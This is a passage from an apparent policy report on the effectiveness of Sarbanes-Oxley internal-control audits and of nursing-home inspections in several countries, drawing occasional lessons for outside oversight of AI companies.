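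Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to examine the controls as well and give a separate opinion, called an *attestation*. Many companies are exempt. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares, which had never had to comply. In 2012 it exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, added another exemption in 2020 for companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue and less than $700 million of publicly held shares.

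The Act doesn't list controls. Each company chooses and documents its own, and the auditor decides which to test, so Section 404 is not a pure test of control catalogues. But the auditor's daily work is much like an audit against the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix, because she mostly checks safeguards that the company says it operates.

### How an auditor finds a material weakness

Suppose a manufacturer counts a sale as revenue when the goods leave its warehouse. Staff who are short of their annual target might record a sale in December for goods that leave in January. To prevent this, a manager compares the invoices with the shipping records at the end of every month.

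The auditor first decides that a large error in the revenue account is plausible. She then assesses the control's design by asking whether the manager's comparison, done properly, would catch a sale recorded too early. Next she tests whether the control operates by picking several months and looking for evidence that the manager made the comparison and followed up any mismatch.

If she finds that he skipped some months, she has found a *deficiency*. She judges how serious it is by considering how large an error could have slipped through and whether another control would have caught it. If there is a reasonable possibility that an error big enough to matter to investors would have gone unnoticed, the deficiency is a material weakness. This is true even if the company recorded every sale correctly that year.

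The opinion describes the controls at the end of the year, so a company that discovers a weakness in June and repairs it by December may not have to report it. Managers and auditors also tend to settle their differences before publishing their opinions. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) compared managers' and auditors' opinions for recent years and found only two cases of disagreement.

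### How often the warning came first

A *restatement* is a company's public correction of accounts it has already published. In *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2011) collected companies that had restated their accounts and that, according to later evidence, had weak controls when they made the original errors. They then examined the control reports that had accompanied the original accounts.

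Only 32.4% of the companies had reported a material weakness at the time. The others told investors that their controls were effective, and their auditors agreed. The share that reported a weakness also fell over the years of the study, so the audits did not seem to be getting better at this with practice.

Rice and Weber then looked at which companies had not reported their weaknesses. Larger companies were less likely to report a weakness, as were companies that needed to raise money, clients of the biggest audit firms, and companies that paid their auditor more for other services, such as tax advice. Companies were more likely to report one if they were in poor financial health, had a history of control problems, or had recently changed their auditor or managers, or if their auditor put in more effort.

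Companies and their auditors seem to have missed some weaknesses and found others without admitting them. If more auditor effort goes with more reports, some auditors probably missed weaknesses because they did too little work. A company's need for new capital should not make its weaknesses harder to find, but it gives managers a reason to argue that a flaw is not material. These are correlations, though, and a large company may simply be harder to audit.

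*Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* studied 56 companies that reported effective controls for 2004, the first year of the requirement, and later filed amended reports disclosing material weaknesses. It compared them with 344 companies that had disclosed theirs straight away. The companies that amended tended to be larger, to use one of the four biggest audit firms and to pay that firm relatively more for non-audit work, which matches Rice and Weber's results. They were also more likely to need a restatement. In some of these cases, people probably found the weak control because of errors in the accounts, although the audit was supposed to find the weak control first.

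More recent evidence is similar. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's investigative agency, GAO, describes a 2023 study by Camélia Radu and Aline Segalin Zanella of companies that had to correct their accounts. Auditors had criticised the controls at 34% of these companies during the period of the errors or the year before. They had approved the controls at the other 66% and revised their opinions only after the problem became public.

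Companies also had little reason to fear penalties for failing to report weaknesses in their controls. Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu followed 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. According to Global Compliance News' *Study Disclosing Internal Control Weaknesses May Backfire* (2015), 134 of them had reported material weaknesses before announcing the restatement. These companies were more likely to face penalties afterwards than those that had reported none. The researchers suggest that managers who have disclosed a weakness cannot easily claim later that they knew nothing about it.

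This gives companies a reason to disclose less, which is the opposite of what a disclosure law is meant to do. The three researchers want stricter enforcement against companies that fail to report, but according to the American Accounting Association, they concede that enforcement will be hard because control reports involve so much judgment. An AI company that must describe its own risks could face the same incentive. If a regulator can use the company's disclosures as evidence against it and rarely discovers what it left out, the company's lawyers will advise it to write less.

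### Why restatements are an imperfect measure

The detection rate of about a third comes only from companies that ended up restating their accounts, so it can make auditors look worse than they are.

Studies that look only at companies that restated their accounts can understate how many weaknesses auditors find, because they leave out companies that repaired a weakness in time. Suppose 100 companies have weaknesses that will put large errors in their accounts unless someone repairs them. Auditors find 60 of the weaknesses, and 45 of those companies make repairs in time. The other 15 publish wrong accounts, as do the 40 companies whose auditors missed the weakness. If all 55 later restate, a researcher who studies them will find that only 15, or 27%, had given a warning, even though auditors found 60% of the weaknesses.

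The bias can also run the other way. Some errors are never discovered, especially if nobody suspects the controls. If only five of the 40 missed cases led to a restatement, the researcher would have a sample of 20 companies, of which 75% had given a warning. Nobody knows how many wrong accounts remain uncorrected, so nobody can say which bias is larger. Rice and Weber acknowledge that their results may not hold for companies whose weak controls never led to a restatement.

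Auditors also classify controls with hindsight. A large error is evidence that a control failed, and auditors routinely revise their opinion of a company's controls after it restates its accounts. A weakness that then seems obvious may have looked like a minor lapse before the error was found.

Restatements also vary in importance. In April 2021, SEC staff issued a statement about a technical point in the accounts of shell companies that raise money to buy another business. Among companies with the five-year exemption for new listings, 31.4% eventually made a material restatement of their 2021 accounts, compared with 9.6% for 2022. Many of the 2021 corrections were weak evidence about the quality of companies' controls. GAO cites an industry report that linked only about 3% of all restatements between 2013 and 2022 to fraud, and about 7% of the material ones.

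### Warnings and later fraud

Congress was mainly worried about fraud, so a study that measures fraud directly is a better test of whether control audits find the failures that matter. Many accountants doubted that the audits would find fraud, because top managers can override almost any control, for example by ordering a subordinate to record a false sale.

Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2017), in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, checked whether auditors' warnings came before the discovery of frauds. In a 2015 version of the paper, they used 14,093 annual opinions from November 2004 to the end of 2007, of which 1,488 reported a material weakness. They identified frauds from settled investor lawsuits and government enforcement cases, and counted only those that came to light within three years after the opinion. They paired companies that had material weaknesses with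 similar companies that did not.

Fraud emerged at 2.49% of the companies with a reported weakness and 0.92% of the matched companies. It was therefore about 2.7 times as common after a warning, but roughly 39 out of 40 warnings were not followed by any known fraud. American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule provides* (2017) reports that auditors had given a warning in only 36 of the 127 fraud cases, or 28%, which is close to the share of warnings in the restatement studies.

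The warnings seem to have been informative about fraud that was already under way. They might instead have caused its discovery by attracting lawyers and regulators, but the link remained when Donelson and colleagues excluded cases in which the legal complaint mentioned the weakness. Companies with reported weaknesses also had more of the unusual accounting patterns that tend to accompany manipulation.

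*Entity-level* weaknesses, which affect the whole company, accounted for the entire link with fraud. Examples are accounting staff who lack training, an ineffective internal audit team and senior managers who set a bad example. *Process-level* weaknesses affect one account or procedure, like the skipped comparison of invoices and shipping records. Companies that had only process-level weaknesses were no more likely than others to turn out to have an undiscovered fraud.

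Donelson and colleagues read the legal documents for the 27 frauds that were already under way when an auditor gave a warning. The auditor reported a weakness in the area of the fraud in only five cases. The auditors had mostly noticed that the company was badly run, while the managers were committing fraud in other areas.

These cases are few and include only frauds that someone eventually exposed. Still, they are evidence against scoring a company by how many individual controls it fails. A reviewer of an AI company might learn more from checking whether its safety staff are competent and can overrule a product manager than from a long list of minor lapses.

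### From Auditing Standard 2 to Auditing Standard 5

In 2004, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US nonprofit that Sarbanes-Oxley created to oversee auditors, issued detailed instructions for testing controls as Auditing Standard 2. Companies complained that auditors were spending too much time on trivial controls. In 2007, with section 404 itself unchanged, the PCAOB replaced the standard with Auditing Standard 5, which focuses audits on the greatest risks.

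| Auditor's task | Auditing Standard 2 (2004) | Auditing Standard 5 (2007) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | Broad coverage of significant accounts and locations | Start with the accounts as a whole and company-wide controls, then follow the risk down to particular accounts |
| Tracing transactions from start to finish | At least one from every major class, each year | Where this is the best way to understand what could go wrong |
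| Using tests by the company's own staff | The auditor's own work must supply the main evidence | More reliance allowed if the staff are competent and objective and the risk is low |
| Using knowledge from earlier years | Each year's audit must stand on its own | Past results can reduce this year's testing |
| Management's process for assessing controls | Evaluate it and give an opinion on management's assessment | No separate opinion |

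The change is a partial test of displacement, the risk in the multitask model that effort on checkable work takes time away from more useful work. If Auditing Standard 2 had made auditors waste time, the new standard should have saved money without causing them to miss more weaknesses.

Auditing Standard 5 did save money. SEC staff reported in 2011 that audit fees had risen steeply when section 404 first took effect, and that compliance costs fell by a statistically significant amount after the new standard and the SEC's matching guidance for managers. The standard's effect on detection is much less clear. The number of reported weaknesses fell every year from 2004 to 2007, but the old standard applied for nearly all of that period, and companies may have been repairing their controls. The share of warnings that Rice and Weber measured also began falling too early for Auditing Standard 5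 to be the only cause.

The fraud study partly supports the new approach, since it found that company-wide weaknesses are the ones that predict fraud. However, auditors found almost all of those weaknesses under the older standard, Auditing Standard 2. They may have wasted effort on small controls under that standard, but they still noticed large problems.

The PCAOB later found that many auditors were doing too little under the new standard. In 2010, its inspectors reviewed 309 control audits at eight major firms. In 46 of them (15%), the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on the controls, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Finds Problems with Audits of Internal Controls*. In most of those 46 audits, the inspectors also found fault with the audit of the accounts themselves, according to WilmerHale's *PCAOB Criticizes Internal Control Audits*. The failure rate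 rose to 22% in the 2011 inspections, according to CA NeWs Beta's *Internal Control Audit Failures Too High, PCAOB Says* (2012).

Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB finds common threads in ICFR audit deficiencies* (2012) lists insufficient testing and poor evaluation of deficiencies among the common faults. According to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Warns of Deficiencies in Internal Control Audits*, a 2013 PCAOB alert covered more specific problems, including how auditors test *management review controls*, in which a senior manager looks over a report for anything odd. An auditor who relies on such a review can skip testing many smaller controls, which is the kind of efficiency Auditing Standard 5 encourages. But the manager's signature shows only that he had the report in front of him. To judge whether he would have spotted an error, the auditor needs to spend more time finding out what he looked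 for and what he did about anything unusual.

When a standard lets auditors do less work where they judge the risk to be low, auditors who are short of time can use low risk as a justification for doing less. This probably explains some of the failures, but the inspections cannot prove it, because the PCAOB had no comparable figure for Auditing Standard 2 and does not inspect a random sample of audits. An auditor who gathers too little evidence may also still reach the right conclusion about the controls.

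Some audited companies say that the detail has since returned. A member of one company's audit committee, the group of directors who oversee its auditor, told GAO that the auditor's time testing controls had grown from 3,000 hours in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024. Audit fees had risen from about $900,000 to $3 million, which the member attributed to the PCAOB's demands and not to the company's growth. Trade associations told GAO that PCAOB inspectors were raising more minor issues and asking for more documentation. PCAOB officials replied that neither the standard nor their approach to it had changed since 2007.

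Both accounts could be true. Auditing Standard 5 lets an auditor use her judgment, but an inspector who arrives a year later has to decide whether that judgment was reasonable, and paperwork is the easiest evidence to examine. Auditors who expect an inspection will document and test more, even if the standard allows them to do less. One company's experience is weak evidence for this, and GAO found that audit fees in its sample stayed roughly level between 2019 and 2023. Outside experts at AI companies could also document and test more if a regulator will have to check their work later.

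The four largest audit firms' results looked much better in the 2025 inspections than in the 2024 ones, but it is not clear why. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) doubts that audits improved so much in a year. The PCAOB also plans to look harder at audit firms' internal quality-control systems. Its *Supplemental Request for Comment* includes a statement that the existing approach has been "largely reactive" and that faults in single audits often start with a firm's wider systems. Inspecting those systems is sensible if they are the cause, but it would also take inspectors another step away from the company accounts they are meant to protect, which Power warned about in his criticism of auditing.

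No one seems to have measured whether audits of internal controls take up time that accountants would otherwise spend on better ways of finding fraud. Cunningham (2025) told a House subcommittee that Sarbanes-Oxley "too often prioritizes process over performance". Several small biotechnology companies told the SEC that an exemption from auditor attestation would let them spend more on research. The companies' comments show that control audits compete with other uses of a company's money, but they aren't evidence of how accountants would otherwise spend their time.

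### What auditor attestation adds

Auditors' opinions could still be useful even if auditors miss most of the weaknesses that later lead to restatements. SEC staff concluded in 2011 that auditors' tests had generally led companies to disclose deficiencies that managers had not disclosed on their own. Managers who expect an audit may also fix a control beforehand, and that improvement does not appear in the published reports.

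Investors seem to value companies fixing deficiencies in their controls. The SEC cites a 2009 study by Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues of companies that reported control deficiencies and later received a clean opinion from their auditor. The return that investors required on these companies' shares fell by an average of 1.51 percentage points around the time of the clean opinion. In a survey from 2008 and 2009, company insiders who answered a question about auditor attestation said that its benefits outweighed its costs, and their view of it improved with experience. Fewer people answered that question than others in the survey.

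The SEC's 2026 figures allow a rough comparison between companies whose auditors must attest and companies that are exempt.

| Company size under current rules | Must an auditor attest? | Reported a material weakness, yearly average 2021–24 | Share of companies reporting one in 2024 that had done so four years running | Material restatements, yearly average 2021–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Yes | 5.2% | 11.1% | 1.6% |
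| Medium | Yes, with some exceptions | 15.7% | 29.7% | 4.8% |
| Small | No | 41.8% | 69.1% | 5.4% |

The restatement column leaves out newly listed companies with the five-year exemption. Those companies restated more often, at a rate of 14.7%, partly because of the shell companies.

The fourth column is the most favourable to auditors. Small companies with bad controls tend to keep them for years, while companies whose auditors check the controls usually fix them. But many small companies have too few accounting staff to separate duties easily, so they might leave the same weaknesses in place even if an auditor complained every year.

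The last column is less favourable. Small companies were more than twice as likely as medium ones to report weak controls, but only slightly more likely to make material restatements. Many small companies have little or no revenue, so their accounts are simpler and have less to get wrong. The similar restatement rate suggests that the number of reported weaknesses is a poor predictor of how reliable accounts will be when companies differ this much, but it does not prove that attestation is useless.

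The SEC made a better comparison possible in 2020, when it exempted some companies that had previously needed an auditor to attest to their internal controls. Jennifer McCallen and colleagues (2024) compared these companies with others that still had to comply. Far fewer of the exempt companies hired an auditor to do this, but the researchers found no significant difference in the weaknesses that managers disclosed or in the quality of the accounts. The SEC says this result contrasts with earlier work.

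This is the strongest evidence against the requirement, though it applies to low-revenue companies that had recently been through several control audits, and their controls may take years to deteriorate. Auditors must also now consider a company's controls in any ordinary audit of its accounts, so the exempt companies still received some scrutiny. The earlier studies, which mostly found benefits, date from when control audits were new and there were more obvious faults to correct.

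### Current costs and the 2026 proposal

Nobody knows exactly what attestation costs, because audit firms charge a single fee for examining the accounts and the controls together. GAO estimated the cost from 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2020 and 2022. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. Fees had risen by $80,000 the year before, as some companies prepared, and rose by $47,000 the year after. GAO warns that its sample does not represent all companies.

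Companies also pay their own staff to document and test controls, which they must do whether or not an auditor attests. A 2023 survey by the consultancy Protiviti put these internal costs at about $700,000 a year for companies with one location and $1.6 million for those with ten or more. Smaller companies pay less in total but more in proportion to their size. The SEC estimates that less than 6% of exempt companies voluntarily obtained an auditor's attestation in 2024. It points out that managers making this choice may ignore benefits that go to investors in general.

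Pressure to cut these costs has grown. In June 2025, the U.S. House hearing *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* considered a draft bill to change the size thresholds. In May 2026, the SEC proposed its own changes, which would eliminate the middle category. Auditors would have to attest to internal controls only at companies with at least $2 billion of publicly held shares, up from $700 million for the current top category, and only after a company had been filing public reports for five years.

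The proposal would exempt 1,596 more companies, about 60% of those that now need an attestation. Banks among them would still need one under separate rules. At the SEC's 2019 estimate of $210,000 a year per company, the exemption would save about $335 million a year, and probably more, because the affected companies are larger than those the estimate was based on. The 1,146 companies in the remaining top category account for about 93.5% of the value of publicly held shares. The SEC argues that the newly exempt companies are more established than those already exempt, so auditors may find fewer weaknesses in them.

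The law professor George Georgiev (2026) supports simpler categories but opposes the proposal in its current form. He argues that Congress gave new companies a temporary exemption to help them get started, and that the SEC would make exemption the norm for about 81% of the domestic companies it analysed. He also questions whether the SEC has the legal authority to do this. The public comment period closed in July, and the SEC had not adopted the proposal by the end of October.

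## Do detailed standards make inspectors agree? Care homes in the United States and Australia

A public company has one auditor at a time, so researchers can rarely check whether a second auditor would have reached the same opinion of its controls. Nursing homes allow a better test, because governments and researchers have sometimes sent two sets of inspectors into the same home. *Inter-rater reliability* is the degree to which different inspectors reach the same findings. Supporters of detailed requirements expect more precise wording to improve this reliability.

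Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, concluded that Australian nursing-home inspectors, who had 31 broad standards, agreed with each other far more than US inspectors, who had hundreds of specific ones. John Braithwaite, a criminologist, and Valerie Braithwaite, a social scientist trained in psychology, had been studying nursing-home regulation in several countries since 1987 with Toni Makkai and others. The result surprised them, because early in the project they had found the Australian standards embarrassing and had told American regulators that Australia still had a lot of work to do on its guidelines.

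### Thirty-one standards and a thousand rules

Australia introduced its standards in 1987, after a series of scandals and two parliamentary inquiries. The federal government had negotiated them with the states, the industry, unions and consumer groups, and critics dismissed the result as "motherhood statements". Inspectors had a 20-page guide to what they might look for, but no detailed procedures. They rated each standard "met", "action required" or "urgent action required".

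The United States had more than 500 federal standards by 1986. Officials cut them to 357 that year, but a 1987 law added many new ones. States also had their own requirements, so most inspectors were checking more than a thousand in total.

The US list had grown largely because of complaints about inconsistency. When a home failed a broad standard that a similar home had passed, it protested, and the industry association asked for tighter wording. Consumer groups also wanted this, because they thought vague standards were unenforceable. One standard became two, and later each of those became several. People still make this kind of complaint. Local Government Lawyer's *More than 5,000 care homes in England have not been inspected* (2026) quotes Care Inspections UK, an inspection body separate from the regulator, which thinks official ratings rely too much on "subjective judgement".

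One of the 31 Australian standards was "The dignity of residents is respected by nursing home staff." Inspectors applied it, and the related standards on privacy, by asking what mattered to the particular resident. A US rule that presumably had a similar purpose prohibited a man and a woman in adjoining rooms from sharing a toilet. The researchers watched a Chicago inspector find a breach of this rule. Neither resident was able to use the toilet, and a move would have upset them both. He decided to ignore the breach, but warned the managers that a colleague might cite them for it. The home's result therefore depended on which inspector came, even though the rule was clear.

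### Two inspections of the same home

The Australian reliability study covered 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. Thirty government teams, each with two or three inspectors, made their normal visits, which took 6.5 hours on average. During each visit, one of two experienced nurses inspected the home independently for the researchers. The nurse and the team could not discuss the standards until both had rated the home. They then compared their ratings and could change them.

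The researchers added up each home's ratings to get a total score. The reliability coefficient for these totals, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.93 before the discussion and 0.96 after it. Agreement was also high on individual standards that sound subjective. On whether a home had a "homelike environment", the nurse and the team independently chose the same rating out of three in 88% of homes. The homes in the study had more problems than average, and the nurse and the team agreed about as often on bad ratings as on good ones, so the high agreement did not come from passing everything.

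Braithwaite and Braithwaite compared this with three earlier US studies.

| Place | Homes | Time between inspections | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales and Victoria | 50 | None | Reliability of 0.93 for total scores |
| Wisconsin | 20 | About a month | Both teams cited 8% of the 437 deficiencies |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | The second team cited 25% of the regulations that the first team had cited |
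| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | Both teams cited 58% of the deficiencies |

Homes can change between inspections, which may explain some of the disagreement in Wisconsin and Tennessee. But a home usually fixes problems after an inspection, and in both places the second team found more. At the second-highest level of seriousness, Wisconsin's state inspectors cited three deficiencies in the 20 homes, while the federal inspectors who followed them cited 28.

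The larger difficulty is that the US and Australian figures measure different things. Suppose two inspectors check 500 rules and each cites 20 violations, ten of them the same. Of the 30 rules cited by either inspector, both cited only 33%. But they also agreed on the 470 rules that neither cited, so they reached the same verdict on 480 of the 500 rules, or 96%. The US studies reported the overlap in citations, which makes agreement look much lower.

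A rough conversion puts the overlap between the problems found by the Australian nurse and team at 73%. Homes in the study met 18 of the 31 standards on average, which leaves 13 problems. If the nurse and the team each found 13 problems and disagreed about four standards, they would have had 11 problems in common out of 15. That assumes they agreed on about 87% of standards, close to the figure for "homelike environment". On this estimate, Australian inspectors still did better than any of the US teams, but the gap between 73% and 58% is much smaller than the gap between 0.93 and 8%.

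### Why a longer list might produce less agreement

The researchers' first explanation is that nobody can keep a thousand rules in mind. An Australian team spent a combined 13 to 20 hours in a home, or roughly 25 to 40 minutes per standard. Checking a thousand rules at 25 minutes each would take more than 400 hours. Narrow rules are quicker to check than broad standards, but US inspectors still considered it impossible to check them all.

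Each inspector therefore used only some of the rules. One in the Midwest told the researchers that inspectors never used most of the state's rules and used about 10% of them repeatedly. Training affected which rules they used, so nurses tended to find nursing problems and pharmacists tended to find problems with medicines. A team in Chicago thought a home's food was so bad that they would not have time to check the dietary standards properly before their deadline, so they marked all of the standards as met and arranged for a dietitian to come two weeks later. She found that the home had failed many of them.

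US inspectors usually noticed a problem first and then searched for a rule that covered it. The same problem could lead to several citations or none, depending on how hard they searched. They could also choose the consequences by choosing which rule to cite. If they thought managers were trying hard, they could cite a rule that carried no real penalty. If not, they could cite one the home had broken before and record a repeat violation. The long list of rules gave inspectors more ways to use their discretion, although it was meant to limit it. Once a team had matched its problems to rules, the leader marked every other rule as met, often without reading it.

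Australian teams could discuss all 31 standards one by one. For each, they listed the positive and negative evidence that any member had found, and they had to collect more if they had too little. Inspectors who had noticed different things could therefore combine what they knew before choosing a rating. Teams could not easily skip this step, because they had to explain every rating to the home's managers, and a review panel saw their worksheets if the home appealed against a penalty.

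Talking to residents also helped inspectors agree. Companies that ran several homes complained that they had served the same food in two of them and received different ratings. Braithwaite and Braithwaite see no inconsistency in this if one home's residents liked the food and the other's did not. Inspectors can agree on whether residents are satisfied with the food, even if they may never agree on what good food is.

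The researchers also blame detailed inspection procedures. In a New York study, the procedure told inspectors to use a patient's chart to judge whether a pressure sore was healing. One inspector watched staff treat the patient and discovered that the sore was getting worse. The evaluators classed this as an incorrect departure from the procedure. Until October 1990, US inspectors also had to choose residents at random for closer examination. The researchers saw four nurses argue for 37 minutes about whether group therapy counted as physical therapy for the sample. Some inspectors secretly added residents who looked neglected, and the pollution inspections in Gujarat suggest that this was reasonable.

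The argument against long lists is weaker when auditors have time to finish them. At 25 minutes each, one auditor could check the 247 objectives in the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix in less than three weeks. Some objectives, certainly sandboxing, need far longer, but a company could pay for that time. But an auditor with a fixed fee and a deadline would be in much the same position as the Chicago team.

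### Ritualism

In *Regulating Aged Care*, Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007) describe another drawback of detailed requirements. They call it *ritualism*, which means going through the required motions of oversight while losing sight of its purpose. They borrowed the idea from the sociologist Robert Merton.

One administrator's attitude was "Give us the rules and we'll play the game." In one of their examples, inspectors ordered a home to write goals into its residents' care plans, and staff chose goals that were easy to meet, such as "Smoke in room only 3 days a week." Where inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, homes wheeled in people who were asleep. At a Chicago home, care staff could not see the care plans, and when an inspector asked what the plans were for, a nurse said they were there to show the state.

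Other examples involve false records of basic care. Residents who can't move themselves may develop pressure sores if staff don't turn them. Braithwaite and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Bates-Jensen and others, in which staff had recorded turning 95% of at-risk residents every two hours. Researchers who watched found that 78% of residents went more than three hours without being turned. In another study, researchers put invisible fluorescent marks on the knots of physical restraints. Staff had recorded untying the restraints regularly, but the marks showed that in most cases they had not.

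Two inspectors who read only a nursing home's records can agree with each other and still be wrong about the care residents receive. *Inter-rater reliability of nursing home quality indicators in the U.S* compared assessments by research nurses and by homes' own nurses. The two groups agreed well about which residents were incontinent, with a kappa of 0.78 (kappa measures agreement, allowing for chance), but poorly about which residents had little or no activity, at 0.23. Nurses can therefore record incontinence fairly reliably. But in a study of 779 residents that Braithwaite and colleagues describe, those whom staff had listed for scheduled help with using the toilet reported getting no more help than other residents.

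Staff at an AI company could mark monitoring alerts as reviewed in the same way, and an auditor who sampled the log would find it complete. To catch this, the auditor would need a check like the fluorescent mark, such as a harmless test alert that a careful reader could not miss.

Australia's broad standards did not prevent ritualism. After a state inspection on a Friday, one home in New South Wales wrote care plans for 105 residents before a federal inspection it expected on the Monday. Inspectors also encouraged homes to set up residents' committees, and by the end of the 1980s almost every home had one. The president of one committee in a country town told Valerie Braithwaite that they met because the government required it and that nobody ever said anything.

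### Was it the number of standards?

Braithwaite and Braithwaite concede that their claim about the two countries "may simply not be true", because all the studies were small and flawed. Even if it is true, the number of standards may not be the reason.

US regulation was more adversarial, and inspectors expected company lawyers to challenge their findings. In Australia, 93% of directors of nursing had attended a course on the new standards. The course may have taught the whole industry to read vague words the same way, and a similar course on a longer list of standards might also have improved agreement. Australian homes were also smaller, but the researchers found similar agreement in large and small ones.

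The study's design may also have raised the figures. The system was new, and each team knew that an experienced nurse was rating the same home on the same day, so inspectors had good reason to be careful. The study used only two of these nurses and compared them with teams from their own state. The researchers suspected from their fieldwork that there was serious inconsistency between states, but the study could not measure it.

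The best evidence that the length of a set of standards matters comes from the United States. As part of the Wisconsin research, five pairs of nursing-home professionals rated nine homes on just 11 criteria, and their reliability was 0.78. Australian culture cannot explain that result. But nine homes is a very small sample, and the raters were working on a research project, whereas government inspectors had to produce findings that would survive a legal challenge.

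### Later studies in the Netherlands and England

Nobody seems to have tested whether the same inspectors agree more when using a long list or a short one. *Experimental studies to improve the reliability and validity of regulatory judgments* (Tuijn, van den Bergh and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar test with Dutch nursing-home inspectors. Their form had four levels of risk and a list of warning signs they could tick. For pressure sores it listed eight signs, any one of which could justify a rating of "slight risk", so the same rating could mean at least eight different things.

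The researchers rewrote the form and made the ticks compulsory. They randomly assigned 25 inspectors to the old or the new version and asked them to rate 16 written cases. Afterwards, 15 inspectors attended a meeting where they had to agree on how to rank several cases by risk. They then rated new, similar cases on the old form. Three former inspectors had already decided the correct rating for each case.

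| | Old form | New form | Old form after the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability, staff professionalism | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Reliability, pressure sores | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Average distance from the correct rating, staff professionalism | 0.26 too lenient | 0.77 too strict | 0.85 too strict |
| Average distance from the correct rating, pressure sores | 0.06 too lenient | 0.43 too strict | 0.37 too strict |

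The new form made little difference to agreement, but the meeting improved it. This fits the Braithwaites' view that discussion among inspectors matters more than exact wording. The comparison is imperfect because the inspectors who came to the meeting were not a random group, and nobody trained the others to use the new form. The coefficients are lower than the Australian ones partly because the researchers chose only cases of slight or high risk, which are hard to tell apart.

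The lower half of the table shows that after the meeting, inspectors ranked the cases more like the former inspectors had, but their average rating was further from the correct one than before. They may have talked each other into being too strict, or the second set of cases may have looked worse. Tuijn and colleagues also estimated that sending more inspectors to each home would increase reliability, with smaller gains after the third inspector.

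Too little structure also causes problems. In *Evaluating instruments for regulation of health care in the Netherlands*, Tuijn, Robben and colleagues (2011) found that when inspectors used a loosely structured form, the topics they discussed varied widely between visits, and inspectors did not always raise signs of risk that the regulator already had. A required list of topics would have prevented this, even without detailed rules for rating them.

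England's Care Quality Commission moved towards the Australian approach in 2013, when it began testing hospital inspections based on expert judgment and broad standards instead of a detailed checklist. Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016), in *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, asked 286 of the Commission's inspectors to read ten short extracts from earlier reports. The inspectors gave each extract one of four ratings, from "inadequate" to "outstanding", and decided whether it was mainly about safety, effectiveness, caring, responsiveness or leadership.

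Agreement on the ratings was good, at about 0.79 for individuals and 0.85 for groups of five, which the researchers simulated by majority vote. Agreement on the subject was much weaker, at 0.34 and 0.55. A lack of translators, for example, makes a hospital both less safe and less responsive to its patients. Some of the US disagreement probably arose in the same way, because inspectors could record the same problem in many places on a list of 500 standards. Inspectors also differed over how much credit to give for improvement. In one discussion, an inspector objected to a "good" rating for a department that had made three serious, preventable errors in six months, while a colleague thought its response to them was the best he had seen.

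Boyd and colleagues gave everyone the same text, so they could not test whether inspectors would have found the same evidence. In the Australian study, about half of the disagreements arose because the nurse and the team had collected different information. Still, the method takes few resources, and outside assessors of AI companies could use it by separately rating the same transcripts and incident records.

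An older English study shows how a regulator could raise agreement between inspectors without improving inspections. Gibbs and Sinclair tested a checklist in 48 residential care homes, with four weeks between inspections. Its reliability was only 0.38, but rose to 0.67 when they kept only the most reliable items. Unless the discarded items were unimportant, inspectors using the shorter list would agree more but no longer check some things that matter.

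### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Inspectors can agree with each other and still all make the same error. Researchers who compared formulas with experts could detect this kind of error by checking predictions against later events, but the Australian study had no such check. The closest it had was a survey of 410 directors of nursing, who rated their own homes soon after an inspection. Their total scores correlated with the inspectors' at 0.88, but many of the directors had probably already heard what the inspectors thought.

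Braithwaite and Braithwaite admit that Australian inspectors may have agreed partly because their checks were not very thorough. One standard said that homes should help residents keep control of their own money. Inspectors asked the person in charge of residents' accounts how the system worked, looked at some documents, and asked residents and visitors whether they had any problems. Two inspectors who did this would usually reach the same rating. If one of them had audited every account, she might have found that the home was stealing from its residents, and her more accurate rating would have reduced agreement.

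A detailed checklist does not guarantee accuracy either. *Inter-rater reliability and validity of good pharmacy practices measures* tested a 67-item checklist for public pharmacies in Uganda. Its designers had piloted it thoroughly and trained the inspectors. On a typical item, inspectors agreed with each other 71% of the time and with an expert 69% of the time. District inspectors made the right certification decision at only three of eight pharmacies. They approved four that should have failed, misjudging just one critical item in each case.

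US nursing-home inspectors found one serious danger that Australian inspectors missed. US procedures required a systematic check for errors in giving residents their medicines, and inspectors often found error rates of 10% or more. Australian inspectors had no such requirement and consistently missed these errors. Braithwaite and Braithwaite otherwise wanted fewer rules, but they thought Australia should copy some of these American checks, such as systematically watching staff treat residents. Australia's care homes had further scandals in later decades, even though the researchers had measured high agreement among Australian inspectors.

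## Can a care provider pass inspection and still be dangerous?

Inspectors can agree with each other and still miss a dangerous care home. Official reviews in Australia, the United States and England have examined what inspectors missed, and some also recorded who noticed the danger first.

### Oakden

Oakden, a state-run facility in Adelaide, housed older people with severe dementia or complex mental illness. In 1998 two of its wards sought federal funding as a nursing home, which required accreditation, a certification by federal inspectors that they met national standards. Australia had by then replaced its 31 standards with 44 "expected outcomes", most just as broad. One required that residents receive "appropriate clinical care".

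*Review of National Aged Care Quality Regulatory Processes* (Carnell and Paterson, 2017), written for the federal government, traced Oakden's inspection record. These were the main audits.

| Date | Reason for the audit | Length | Outcomes met |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2007 | Reports of poor care | Nine days | 18 of 44 |
| March 2008 | A resident's death | Five days | 30 of 44 |
| August 2008 | Accreditation due to expire | Three days | 44 of 44 |
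| February 2009 | Accreditation due to expire | Three days | 44 of 44 |
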